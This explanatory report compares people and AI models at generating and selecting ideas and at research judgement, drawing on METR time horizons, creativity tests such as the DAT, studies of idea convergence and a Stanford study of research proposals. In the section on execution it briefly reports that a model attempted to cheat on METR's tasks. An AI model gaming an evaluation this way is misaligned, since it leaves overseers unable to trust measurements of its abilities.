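# Where human judgement still outperforms AI: idea generation and high-level systems architecture

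## What is being compared, and who says people still lead

In 2026 it became common, above all in software and AI research, to say that AI systems do intellectual work well once somebody has said what is wanted, but that people are still better at having ideas, choosing among them and designing large systems. Whether this is right affects which human skills employers will go on paying for, and how soon AI companies could leave the development of new AI to AI itself.

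The AI systems compared here are mostly language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People can ask them for ideas, code or judgements. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps towards a goal. A coding agent is an agent that works on software. Execution means carrying out a task whose goal somebody has already set. A supervisor is a person who sets goals for AI systems, steers them, and accepts or rejects their work.

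The skills at which people supposedly still lead need separate definitions, because "having ideas" can mean several of them. Idea generation is producing candidate ideas, before anyone selects or tests them. Selection is deciding which candidates deserve time and money. System architecture means making the few decisions about a system's parts, boundaries and data flow that are hard to change later. A person or a model can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

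### Who makes the claim

The most detailed version comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist in its judgement about which goals to choose. They place the human advantage in "research taste", which they describe as choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. They say this advantage holds "for now", and they take seriously the possibility that taste is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. They also do not think a lasting human lead would slow AI research very much, because they see most progress as coming from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already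 does well.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed with a narrower statement on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how it uses agents in its own research. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still choose what the research should aim at, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. This statement is about who has authority, and it is weak evidence about ability because a company could keep those decisions in human hands for safety even if its models made them better.

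Olivia Moore, an investor at the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, divides the work between people and AI in the title of *Humans Are for Ideas, AI Is for Execution* (Moore, 2026), which she wrote after a few days with a single agent. She gave the agent a new account on the social network X and told it to make the account grow. It worked out a posting rhythm and reply tactics, wrote clean copy and made charts. But its ideas recombined opinions already in circulation, and the crisis it staged about being an AI got 120 views and no likes. The test is very weak evidence about AI in general, because it had no human competitor and the agent ran on Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap line of models. By execution, Moore means throughput, a known task done at volume, and she expressly excludes taste and strategy.

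Claims made since October are similar, but they rest on more data and express more doubt. In *The jagged frontier*, the November instalment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI still called people "central to AI development". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents continued to struggle with research judgement, experiment planning and software quality. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in generating ideas for long. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a fuller version of what appears to be the same remark. In it, the researcher claims to know better than the models which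 ideas deserve attention, and doubts that this will last. This version is about selecting ideas rather than generating them, two skills that press accounts easily confuse.

Outside evidence comes mainly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October, and Anthropic staff told it that research advances mostly with AI as an assistant and seldom through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that the autonomous share would soon grow. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

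Two weeks later METR published its own tests, some of which required judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results, relaying MIT Technology Review. The results support the claim more directly than any company's description of its own habits, though two tasks cover only a small part of what "judgement" might mean. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

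### Three rungs of work

Anthropic describes work as a ladder that its employees climb with experience. At the bottom, they get a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. Further up, they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which goals are worth pursuing, typically by asking what the team should build next quarter.

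Anthropic says Claude has moved past the bottom level and is well established in the middle one. One of its examples is a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. The goal was clear, but nobody had told Claude how to reach it. Claude tested one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two to three days.

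Idea generation happens at more than one level. An engineer with a slow network generates candidate causes, and a team planning its quarter generates candidate projects. Selection belongs mostly at the top level, with the choice of goals, though deciding which of six suspected causes to check first also involves some selection. Architecture is harder to place because it involves both method and goals. When a client wants a booking system, the architect works out its parts, which is a question of method. But the client rarely says how much speed to give up for security or which future changes should be easy, so the architect also decides part of the goal.

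People could therefore be better than AI at choosing goals without being better at finding methods. In an Anthropic project of April 2026, agents designed every experiment once people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Moore's agent had a clear goal but failed to find a method, which is a failure in the middle of Anthropic's ladder, where the company reports success. The weaker model may explain some of that difference. The kind of task probably matters too, because an agent fixing a crashed job can tell within minutes whether the fix has worked, while an audience responds slowly and for reasons that are hard to read.

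### How far execution has come

The usual measure of execution is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; for the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes several times faster.

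By this measure, Claude Opus 3 stood at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours two years later. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the newest measurements, on public models, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports both figures, from the news site The Information, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

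Such numbers are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to bound its ability from above (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR came to regard estimates over 16 hours as unreliable on that set, and the new version adds tasks with much longer estimated human times. The horizon METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June also depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026).

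A deeper objection concerns the tasks themselves. They are self-contained and come with full instructions, and a program can score the results. Lee observes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and the goal may shift along the way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tried to estimate the difference using data that OpenAI and Google released about agents working inside the two companies. He calculates that the agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour. Based on the benchmark trend, one would expect tasks 33 to 41 times as long.

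Naam's ratio depends on his choice of an 80% success rate and on an extrapolation, since he infers the benchmark figure for current models from a general index of AI capability. OpenAI's own November figures are more modest, with agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Even so, completing just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far from an even chance at a week's work. The gap in task length is around tenfold or more, and a good part of it may come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks.

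### What "better than people" depends on

Anyone who compares a model with people has to decide which people to use, whether to count average or best output, whether to give both sides equal time or equal money, and who judges the result. The same model can win or lose depending on these choices.

METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended leading universities. But they start without any knowledge of the project, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of that time, so a model that keeps pace with the contractor could still be far behind the expert.

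The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, is a small example of the difference between average and best output. METR set six AI models to work on it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the resulting ideas could in principle go into the project but that many were not very original, and he praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The unoriginal ideas lower the models' average, but they don't matter to somebody who needs one good idea and can easily recognise it. Human output varies too. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, the strongest model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but models won only about 20% of the time when the human move was already strong.

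Whether people or AI come out ahead can depend on whether the comparison measures time or money. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, and the company estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This comparison includes the researcher's hours but not the cost of the model's computing. In the speedrun, METR compared spending instead. It estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, and it allowed each AI model up to $10,000 per run. METR then estimated the budget at which people and the model achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The model is better value only below that budget. The estimates for the six models ranged from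 $0 to $3,300, so people did better than even the best model on larger budgets. METR calls the human cost very uncertain. The models also started from a version that others had already optimised heavily, which may have left them fewer easy gains.

The choice of grader can affect a result as much as the choice of what to compare. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also graded the sessions, passing those in which the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. A grader from the same model family may miss the same errors as the agent, and if a user accepts poor work without complaint, the grader has no correction to find. Automatic tests can also miss errors because they cover only what somebody thought to test. When METR replaced algorithmic scoring with an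 assessment of the work as a whole, the agents' measured performance dropped substantially.

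## Everyday creative ideas: quality and variety

Psychologists tested idea generation long before language models existed, and researchers now give the same tests to people and to models. Most of the tasks are small and ordinary, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, writing a metaphor about time, or proposing a cheap product for students. Success at them is weak evidence that a model could come up with a new research programme. But the human samples are large, and researchers can measure the quality of each idea separately from variety, meaning how much the ideas in a set differ from one another.

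### How a language model produces a list of ideas

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. In a process called sampling, the software then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The model continues the text of the prompt, which consists of the user's request and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, so a different prompt leads to different probabilities.

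Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" 60%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%. At a temperature of 1, these figures don't change. At 0.5, "river" rises to 78% and "weaver" drops to 2%. At 2, "river" drops to 47% and "weaver" rises to 19%. A high temperature makes rarer ideas more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely, which limits how high users can set it.

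When a user asks for ten ideas in one reply, the model can avoid repeating itself because the earlier ideas are already in the conversation. A new conversation starts without them, so two users who type the same request draw from the same probabilities, and neither can see whether the other got the same answer.

### A creativity test, step by step

In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object and human raters judge how original the uses are, which is slow and subjective. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) avoids human rating. People write ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible in meaning and use, and a program can score them.

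Suppose somebody writes the words elephant, microscope, justice, volcano, teapot, rhythm, debt, moss, hinge and carnival. In the standard version, the program scores the first seven valid words, so the last three are spares in case of spelling mistakes. It looks up each word in GloVe, a database that represents a word as a long row of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. For each pair of words, the program calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two rows of numbers point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. It subtracts the similarity from 1 and multiplies by 100 to get a distance. The score is the average distance across all 21 pairs.

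In a made-up example, "elephant" and "microscope" have a similarity of 0.15, and so a distance of 85, and the whole list averages 83. Replacing "justice" with "giraffe" changes six of the 21 pairs. If those six distances averaged 88 before, and elephant–giraffe is now only 30 while the other five average 82, the score falls by about four points, to 79. That is a large drop from changing one word, since human scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about 6.6 points.

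People who do well on the DAT also tend to do well on other creativity tests, but Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, object that it measures only novelty, with no component for usefulness. To check whether the test is valid for language models, they compared the models with two uncreative programs, one that draws random words from a dictionary and one that exploits the scoring method. On a revised test that also rewards appropriateness, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while the more advanced families gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

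### Models against 100,000 people

The largest comparison on the DAT, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), used the scores of 100,000 English-speaking visitors to the test's website, balanced by age and sex. Each model took the test 500 times, always in a new conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro scored close to that average. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, did markedly worse than GPT-4. Every model scored higher with the test's real instructions than when the researchers asked only for ten words, so the models were at least responding to the instructions.

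At the highest of three temperatures, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, better than 72% of the people. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about 0.6 standard deviations above the human average. Three years earlier, *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people when set to always output the most probable word. The difference probably comes from the settings and the people the model was compared with.

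Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested a longer list of models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still. A model can beat nearly three quarters of people and still fall short of both averages. On a bell curve, the average of the top half is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, a level that only about one person in five exceeds, and the average of the top tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above it. Jay Olson, who developed the DAT, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "a big chunk of people" can outperform the models, which is a fair description.

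Another problem with the top-tenth comparison is that it sets the best people against a model's average answer. Other studies compare the best of both more directly, and people still do better. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models and found that only 0.28% of their responses reached the level of the top 10% of human responses. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, by Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and co-authors, found that models did no better than people on the DAT on average, and that people led among the highest scores.

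Most of these models are now old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and even the newest model in the 100,000-person study is more than a year behind the current ones. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares 35 models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a separate sample of 26,585 people, who averaged 80.9. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. If the paper's fitted curve expresses model size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it implies scores of about 75 to 78 for the ChatGPT family, below the human average, and about 83 for large models from Kimi and Mistral. These are fitted values, not measured ones, and Zhuo and colleagues had to guess the size of every closed model. Still, three years of general progress do not seem to have produced a comparable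 improvement on this test.

Perhaps nobody has tried to produce one. Companies train models to solve problems and give helpful answers, and have little commercial reason to train them to name unrelated nouns.

People have a clearer lead over AI in longer writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had models write haikus and film synopses, and measured how much the words in each text varied in meaning. Human texts scored above GPT-4's on both. The human haikus came from a dedicated website and the synopses from a film database, so the models were probably being compared with many practised writers. A measure based on how well a text can be compressed reversed the result for synopses, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single automatic score.

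### When people judge the ideas

Unlike a word list, an idea for a product or a party has a purpose, and researchers generally use human judges to assess such ideas. In *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, Biskjaer and de Rooij pooled 115 effect sizes from 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of scores, which makes studies with different scales comparable. The pooled effect favoured AI, but it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI ideas at first looked more original, but the researchers found that a few studies with very large effects accounted for the difference.

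Dolan (2025) reports in *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* that the judges did not know which ideas came from AI. The models included Claude and versions of GPT from GPT-3 to GPT-4. No GPT version had a significant advantage over people when the researchers analysed it separately, though all these versions are now out of date. A non-significant result from 17 very different studies is also compatible with a real difference in either direction, so it is better evidence against the early claims of AI superiority than for equality between AI and people.

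A newer review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), is more favourable to AI. It reports that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, with effect sizes from about 0.5 to 2.6. At 0.5 the average AI answer beats roughly 69% of human answers, and at 2.6 more than 99%. This wide range suggests that the studies are measuring different things. Huang and colleagues give one reason for it, that the AI advantage depends partly on models producing more ideas. They also selected the studies they discuss rather than pooling every study that met fixed criteria, so their range should not replace the meta-analysis.

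Length can distort scores as well. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment with 202 students in which human judges preferred the ideas of human pairs to those of people working with ChatGPT. An automatic scorer rated the ChatGPT group's ideas higher, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the greater length of the group's answers.

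In the best-known study of product ideas, AI clearly outperformed people. *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared 200 ideas that university students had written with 200 from GPT-4, all for a product that would appeal to students and cost less than $50. GPT-4 wrote half of its ideas after receiving examples of good ones. Consumers then said how likely they would be to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40% for the students' ideas, 47% for those GPT-4 wrote without examples and 49% for those it wrote with them. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

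People dominate the top tenth on the word test, while GPT-4 dominated it in the product study. The different criteria probably explain most of this. The DAT rewards words that few others would combine, but a student shopping for a lamp may be quite happy with a product that sounds familiar. Consumers rated the students' ideas as slightly more novel but still said they would buy GPT-4's. The study measured purchase intentions rather than sales, and it compared GPT-4 with students on a course rather than professional product designers. Even so, GPT-4 was an early model in this comparison, and it already beat a plausible group of human competitors at a task a company would pay for.

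### The same ideas again and again

A DAT score measures the distances between words within one list, so it cannot detect when separate lists are nearly identical. In the 100,000-person study, the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4, the best performer in the main comparison, put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes classroom experiments by Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University. Uzzi says chatbots fill their lists from about 850 of the roughly 50,000 words in the language.

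Each of those lists could be good, and a user who sees only one loses nothing through the repetition. The repetition becomes a problem when one user collects hundreds of answers hoping to find a rare good one, or when thousands of users each believe their idea is original.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this second effect in short fiction. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers considered the assisted stories more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

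*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed data from earlier experiments on ChatGPT and creativity. In one task, participants invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine participants independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The participants without ChatGPT all had different ideas. This task was narrow, and the effect is usually weaker. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of people creating with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety.

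Different models also produce similar answers, so consulting several may add little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into rows of numbers, much as the DAT does with words, and calculated how similar they were. In 79% of cases, the answers from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer, both in the Qwen family, wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

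Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study could not show whether a similarity of 0.8 is high, because its only reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a good deal of vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same question could therefore account for about half of the apparent convergence at that threshold, or somewhat less, and the rest still needs an explanation.

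*Artificial Hivemind*'best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, where it reports that the answers fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90% of the answers used the river and only 3% used weaving, with the rest spread across rarer comparisons. In their own data, from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used the river. The claim of two groups was therefore wrong, but the answers still varied little. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so answers on other subjects should vary more.

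Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might also repeat that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small group of paid online participants, but gave up on the data because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. The DAT does have human data, which show a very large difference between people and models. For metaphors and mottos, it is unclear how much more repetitive the models are than people.

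### Why answers converge

A common explanation is the way companies finish training their models. After a model learns from a large body of text, people compare pairs of its answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then adjusts the language model to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to favour the familiar-sounding one even if both are equally good. Training amplifies this slight preference. In their analysis, training in effect raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results. With a power of 2, the earlier probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for river, thief and weaver become 78%, 20% and 2%, the same result as halving the temperature. The model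 can still produce a weaver, but users will rarely see one.

Some of the data in *Artificial Hivemind* fit this account. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally good answers higher, and training will then push the language model towards that answer. Nakajima and colleagues also hypothesise that this kind of training makes answers more appropriate but less creative.

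Preference training is unlikely to be the whole cause. Models from different companies may also converge because they learned from many of the same web pages, or from text written by other models. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities and leave the question open. In Dolan's account of their meta-analysis, De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest a simpler explanation, that a request for a creative idea yields the kind of idea people have most often labelled creative, which may no longer be very creative. This would happen even in a model without preference training. A clean test would compare the same model's answers to the same requests before and after preference training, with human answers alongside.

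### Whether better prompting restores variety

If the model can still produce the rarer ideas, but with low probability, a user might bring them out by asking differently. This is a serious objection to the studies of variety, because most of them used plain requests that no experienced user would rely on for brainstorming.

The simplest way to get more varied ideas is to raise the temperature. In the 100,000-person study, GPT-4 repeated fewer words and scored better at higher temperatures. Chen and Ding found that higher temperatures also made some models less stable. Jiang and colleagues reported high similarity between responses at a temperature of 1, and also at 2 with min-p, a method that drops the least probable tokens to keep the text coherent. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never convincingly increased variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

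Fifteen models then wrote metaphors on 12 subjects in response to a plain request and five reworded versions of it. One rewording cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and pick something else. All five rewordings increased the variety of the answers, as measured by the rows of numbers representing them. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%.

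But the number of different ideas barely changed. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an "effective number" of ideas, which equals the plain count when all ideas are equally common and is lower when a few dominate. It rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the best prompts, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, to around 40% or more. Some of these may contain original ideas that do not fit any label, and others may just be obscure. Nobody rated their quality, so it is unclear whether the prompts produced better metaphors or just stranger ones.

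Prompts that change the procedure seem more promising than prompts that ask for originality. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) returned to the task of inventing products for students that would sell for under $50. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4's ideas were less varied than those of groups of people, but they came close when the prompt made the model work in steps. Zhang and colleagues have the model list several answers with their probabilities, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request. When Uzzi asked his chatbot how to do the DAT, it suggested a similar approach of choosing ten broad categories first and then one word from each. He says that people's scores rise sharply when they follow this advice.

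Better prompting therefore restores much of the variety, at least when it forces the model to cover different parts of the subject. The evidence does not yet show that it restores all of it, and the studies that come closest to showing this measure variety by the similarity of texts, which rewording alone can change. Any single prompt also has a limit, because everyone who uses it draws from the same probabilities, though from a wider range than before.

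### The best of many ideas

When someone needs only one good idea, the quality of the best idea matters most. That depends on the average quality of the ideas, how much their quality varies, and how many distinct ideas there are. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of 20 ideas is 1.87 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 200 is 2.75 above it.

On an imaginary rating scale, people's ideas might average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI ideas 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical AI idea would be better, but AI ideas would vary less in quality.

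| Pile of ideas | Calculation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from people | 5 + 1.87 × 1 | 6.9 |
| 20 from AI | 5.4 + 1.87 × 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 200 from AI, all distinct | 5.4 + 2.75 × 0.6 | 7.05 |
| 200 from AI, only 20 distinct | 5.4 + 1.87 × 0.6 | 6.5 |

When people and AI produce the same number of ideas, people come out ahead despite their lower average. AI catches up at about 85 distinct ideas, which a model can produce easily, and is ahead at 200. But if 180 of the 200 are repeats, only 20 distinct ideas remain and people are ahead again. That much repetition is plausible. The 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected contained only 37 different comparisons, most of them very rare, and duplicates are also a problem in AI-generated research ideas.

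The example depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation of the AI ideas were 0.8 instead of 0.6, AI would already be slightly ahead with 20 ideas each. Girotra and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas varied somewhat more in quality than the students' and were better on average, which helps explain why GPT-4 supplied most of the top 40. The DAT results look more like the example, with a decent AI average and few AI answers at the very top. A company would have to measure which of these two cases its task resembles, because people may well be worth their cost in one and not in the other.

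The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the best idea. A person who picks at random will get an average score of 5.4 from AI ideas and 5 from human ones, and so would do better using the AI. The more reliably someone can tell a 7 from a 6, the more they benefit from a wide spread, few duplicates, and combining human and AI ideas.

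## Research ideas before and after they are carried out

The best idea is harder to recognise in research than in product design. A shopper can say at once whether a lamp appeals to her, but a research idea may take months to test, and until then its quality is a matter of opinion. Most comparisons of human and AI research ideas rely on such opinions alone. A group at Stanford University collected opinions too, then paid other researchers to carry out some of the ideas.

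### Experts rate proposals on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. Most were PhD students. Each was paid $300 to write one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as mathematics, coding or social bias. The five with the best ideas got another $1,000. The study focused on prompting because such projects need little computing power, so people could carry them out later.

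For every human proposal, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote one on the same topic. The agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short seed ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament where the model judged pairs of proposals. The human and AI proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in a uniform style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance.

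A group of 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, then wrote 298 reviews without knowing which proposals came from AI. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in all three main analyses. It was about 0.45 standard deviations, so on a bell curve the average AI score would be higher than roughly two thirds of the human scores. The AI proposals also scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

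Si also picked 49 proposals from the agent's output by hand, and only 17 of them matched the agent's choices. His picks had an average overall score of 5.34, against 4.85 for the agent's and 4.68 for the human proposals. His picks scored significantly higher than the human proposals in two of the three analyses. A person choosing among AI ideas may therefore have improved on the model's ranking, at least as judged by other people reading the proposals.

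The human proposals were not their writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The AI proposals were selected through a tournament. The comparison is reasonable for somebody who wants a decent idea within ten days, since a model can generate thousands of candidates and a person can't, but it is a poor test of whether AI can match the idea a good researcher would choose to spend a year on.

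Generating thousands of candidates also had limited benefit, because only about 200 of the 4,000 seeds per topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model to avoid repeating them. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as more seeds were generated, so another thousand would have added little. Si and colleagues counted a seed as a duplicate if its text had a similarity above 0.8 with any earlier one. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to that threshold applies here too, and having more seeds increases the chance of an accidental match. The true number may therefore be higher than 200, though Si and colleagues set the threshold after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand.

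A more serious problem is that the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both ranked it in the top or both in the bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at two large AI conferences reached 66% and 72% on the same measure. Random disagreement can't explain why AI scored higher on average, since it affects AI and human proposals alike, but it makes any single proposal's score almost useless for deciding what to work on.

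### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers each carry out one idea from the earlier study. The researchers named the topics they preferred, then each received an idea at random without being told whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change experimental details but not the proposed method.

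They spent 103 hours each on average, or about 4,400 hours in total. At the rates the group paid, the work and the reviews cost roughly $120,000, excluding computing, which helps explain why most evaluations stop at the proposal. 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing who had each idea. The table compares the ideas' average scores before and after they were carried out.

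| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After the ideas were carried out, the human ideas' scores barely changed, except for a 0.6-point drop in the overall score. The AI ideas lost between one and two points on all four scores, significantly more than the human ideas on each, and went from clearly ahead to slightly behind.

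It is much less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. If every review counts as a separate piece of evidence, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. But four reviews of one project all concern the same experiments, so they are not independent. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 averages, none of the differences was significant. The data therefore support the claim that the AI ideas lost the advantage they had before they were carried out, but not the stronger claim that human ideas led to better research.

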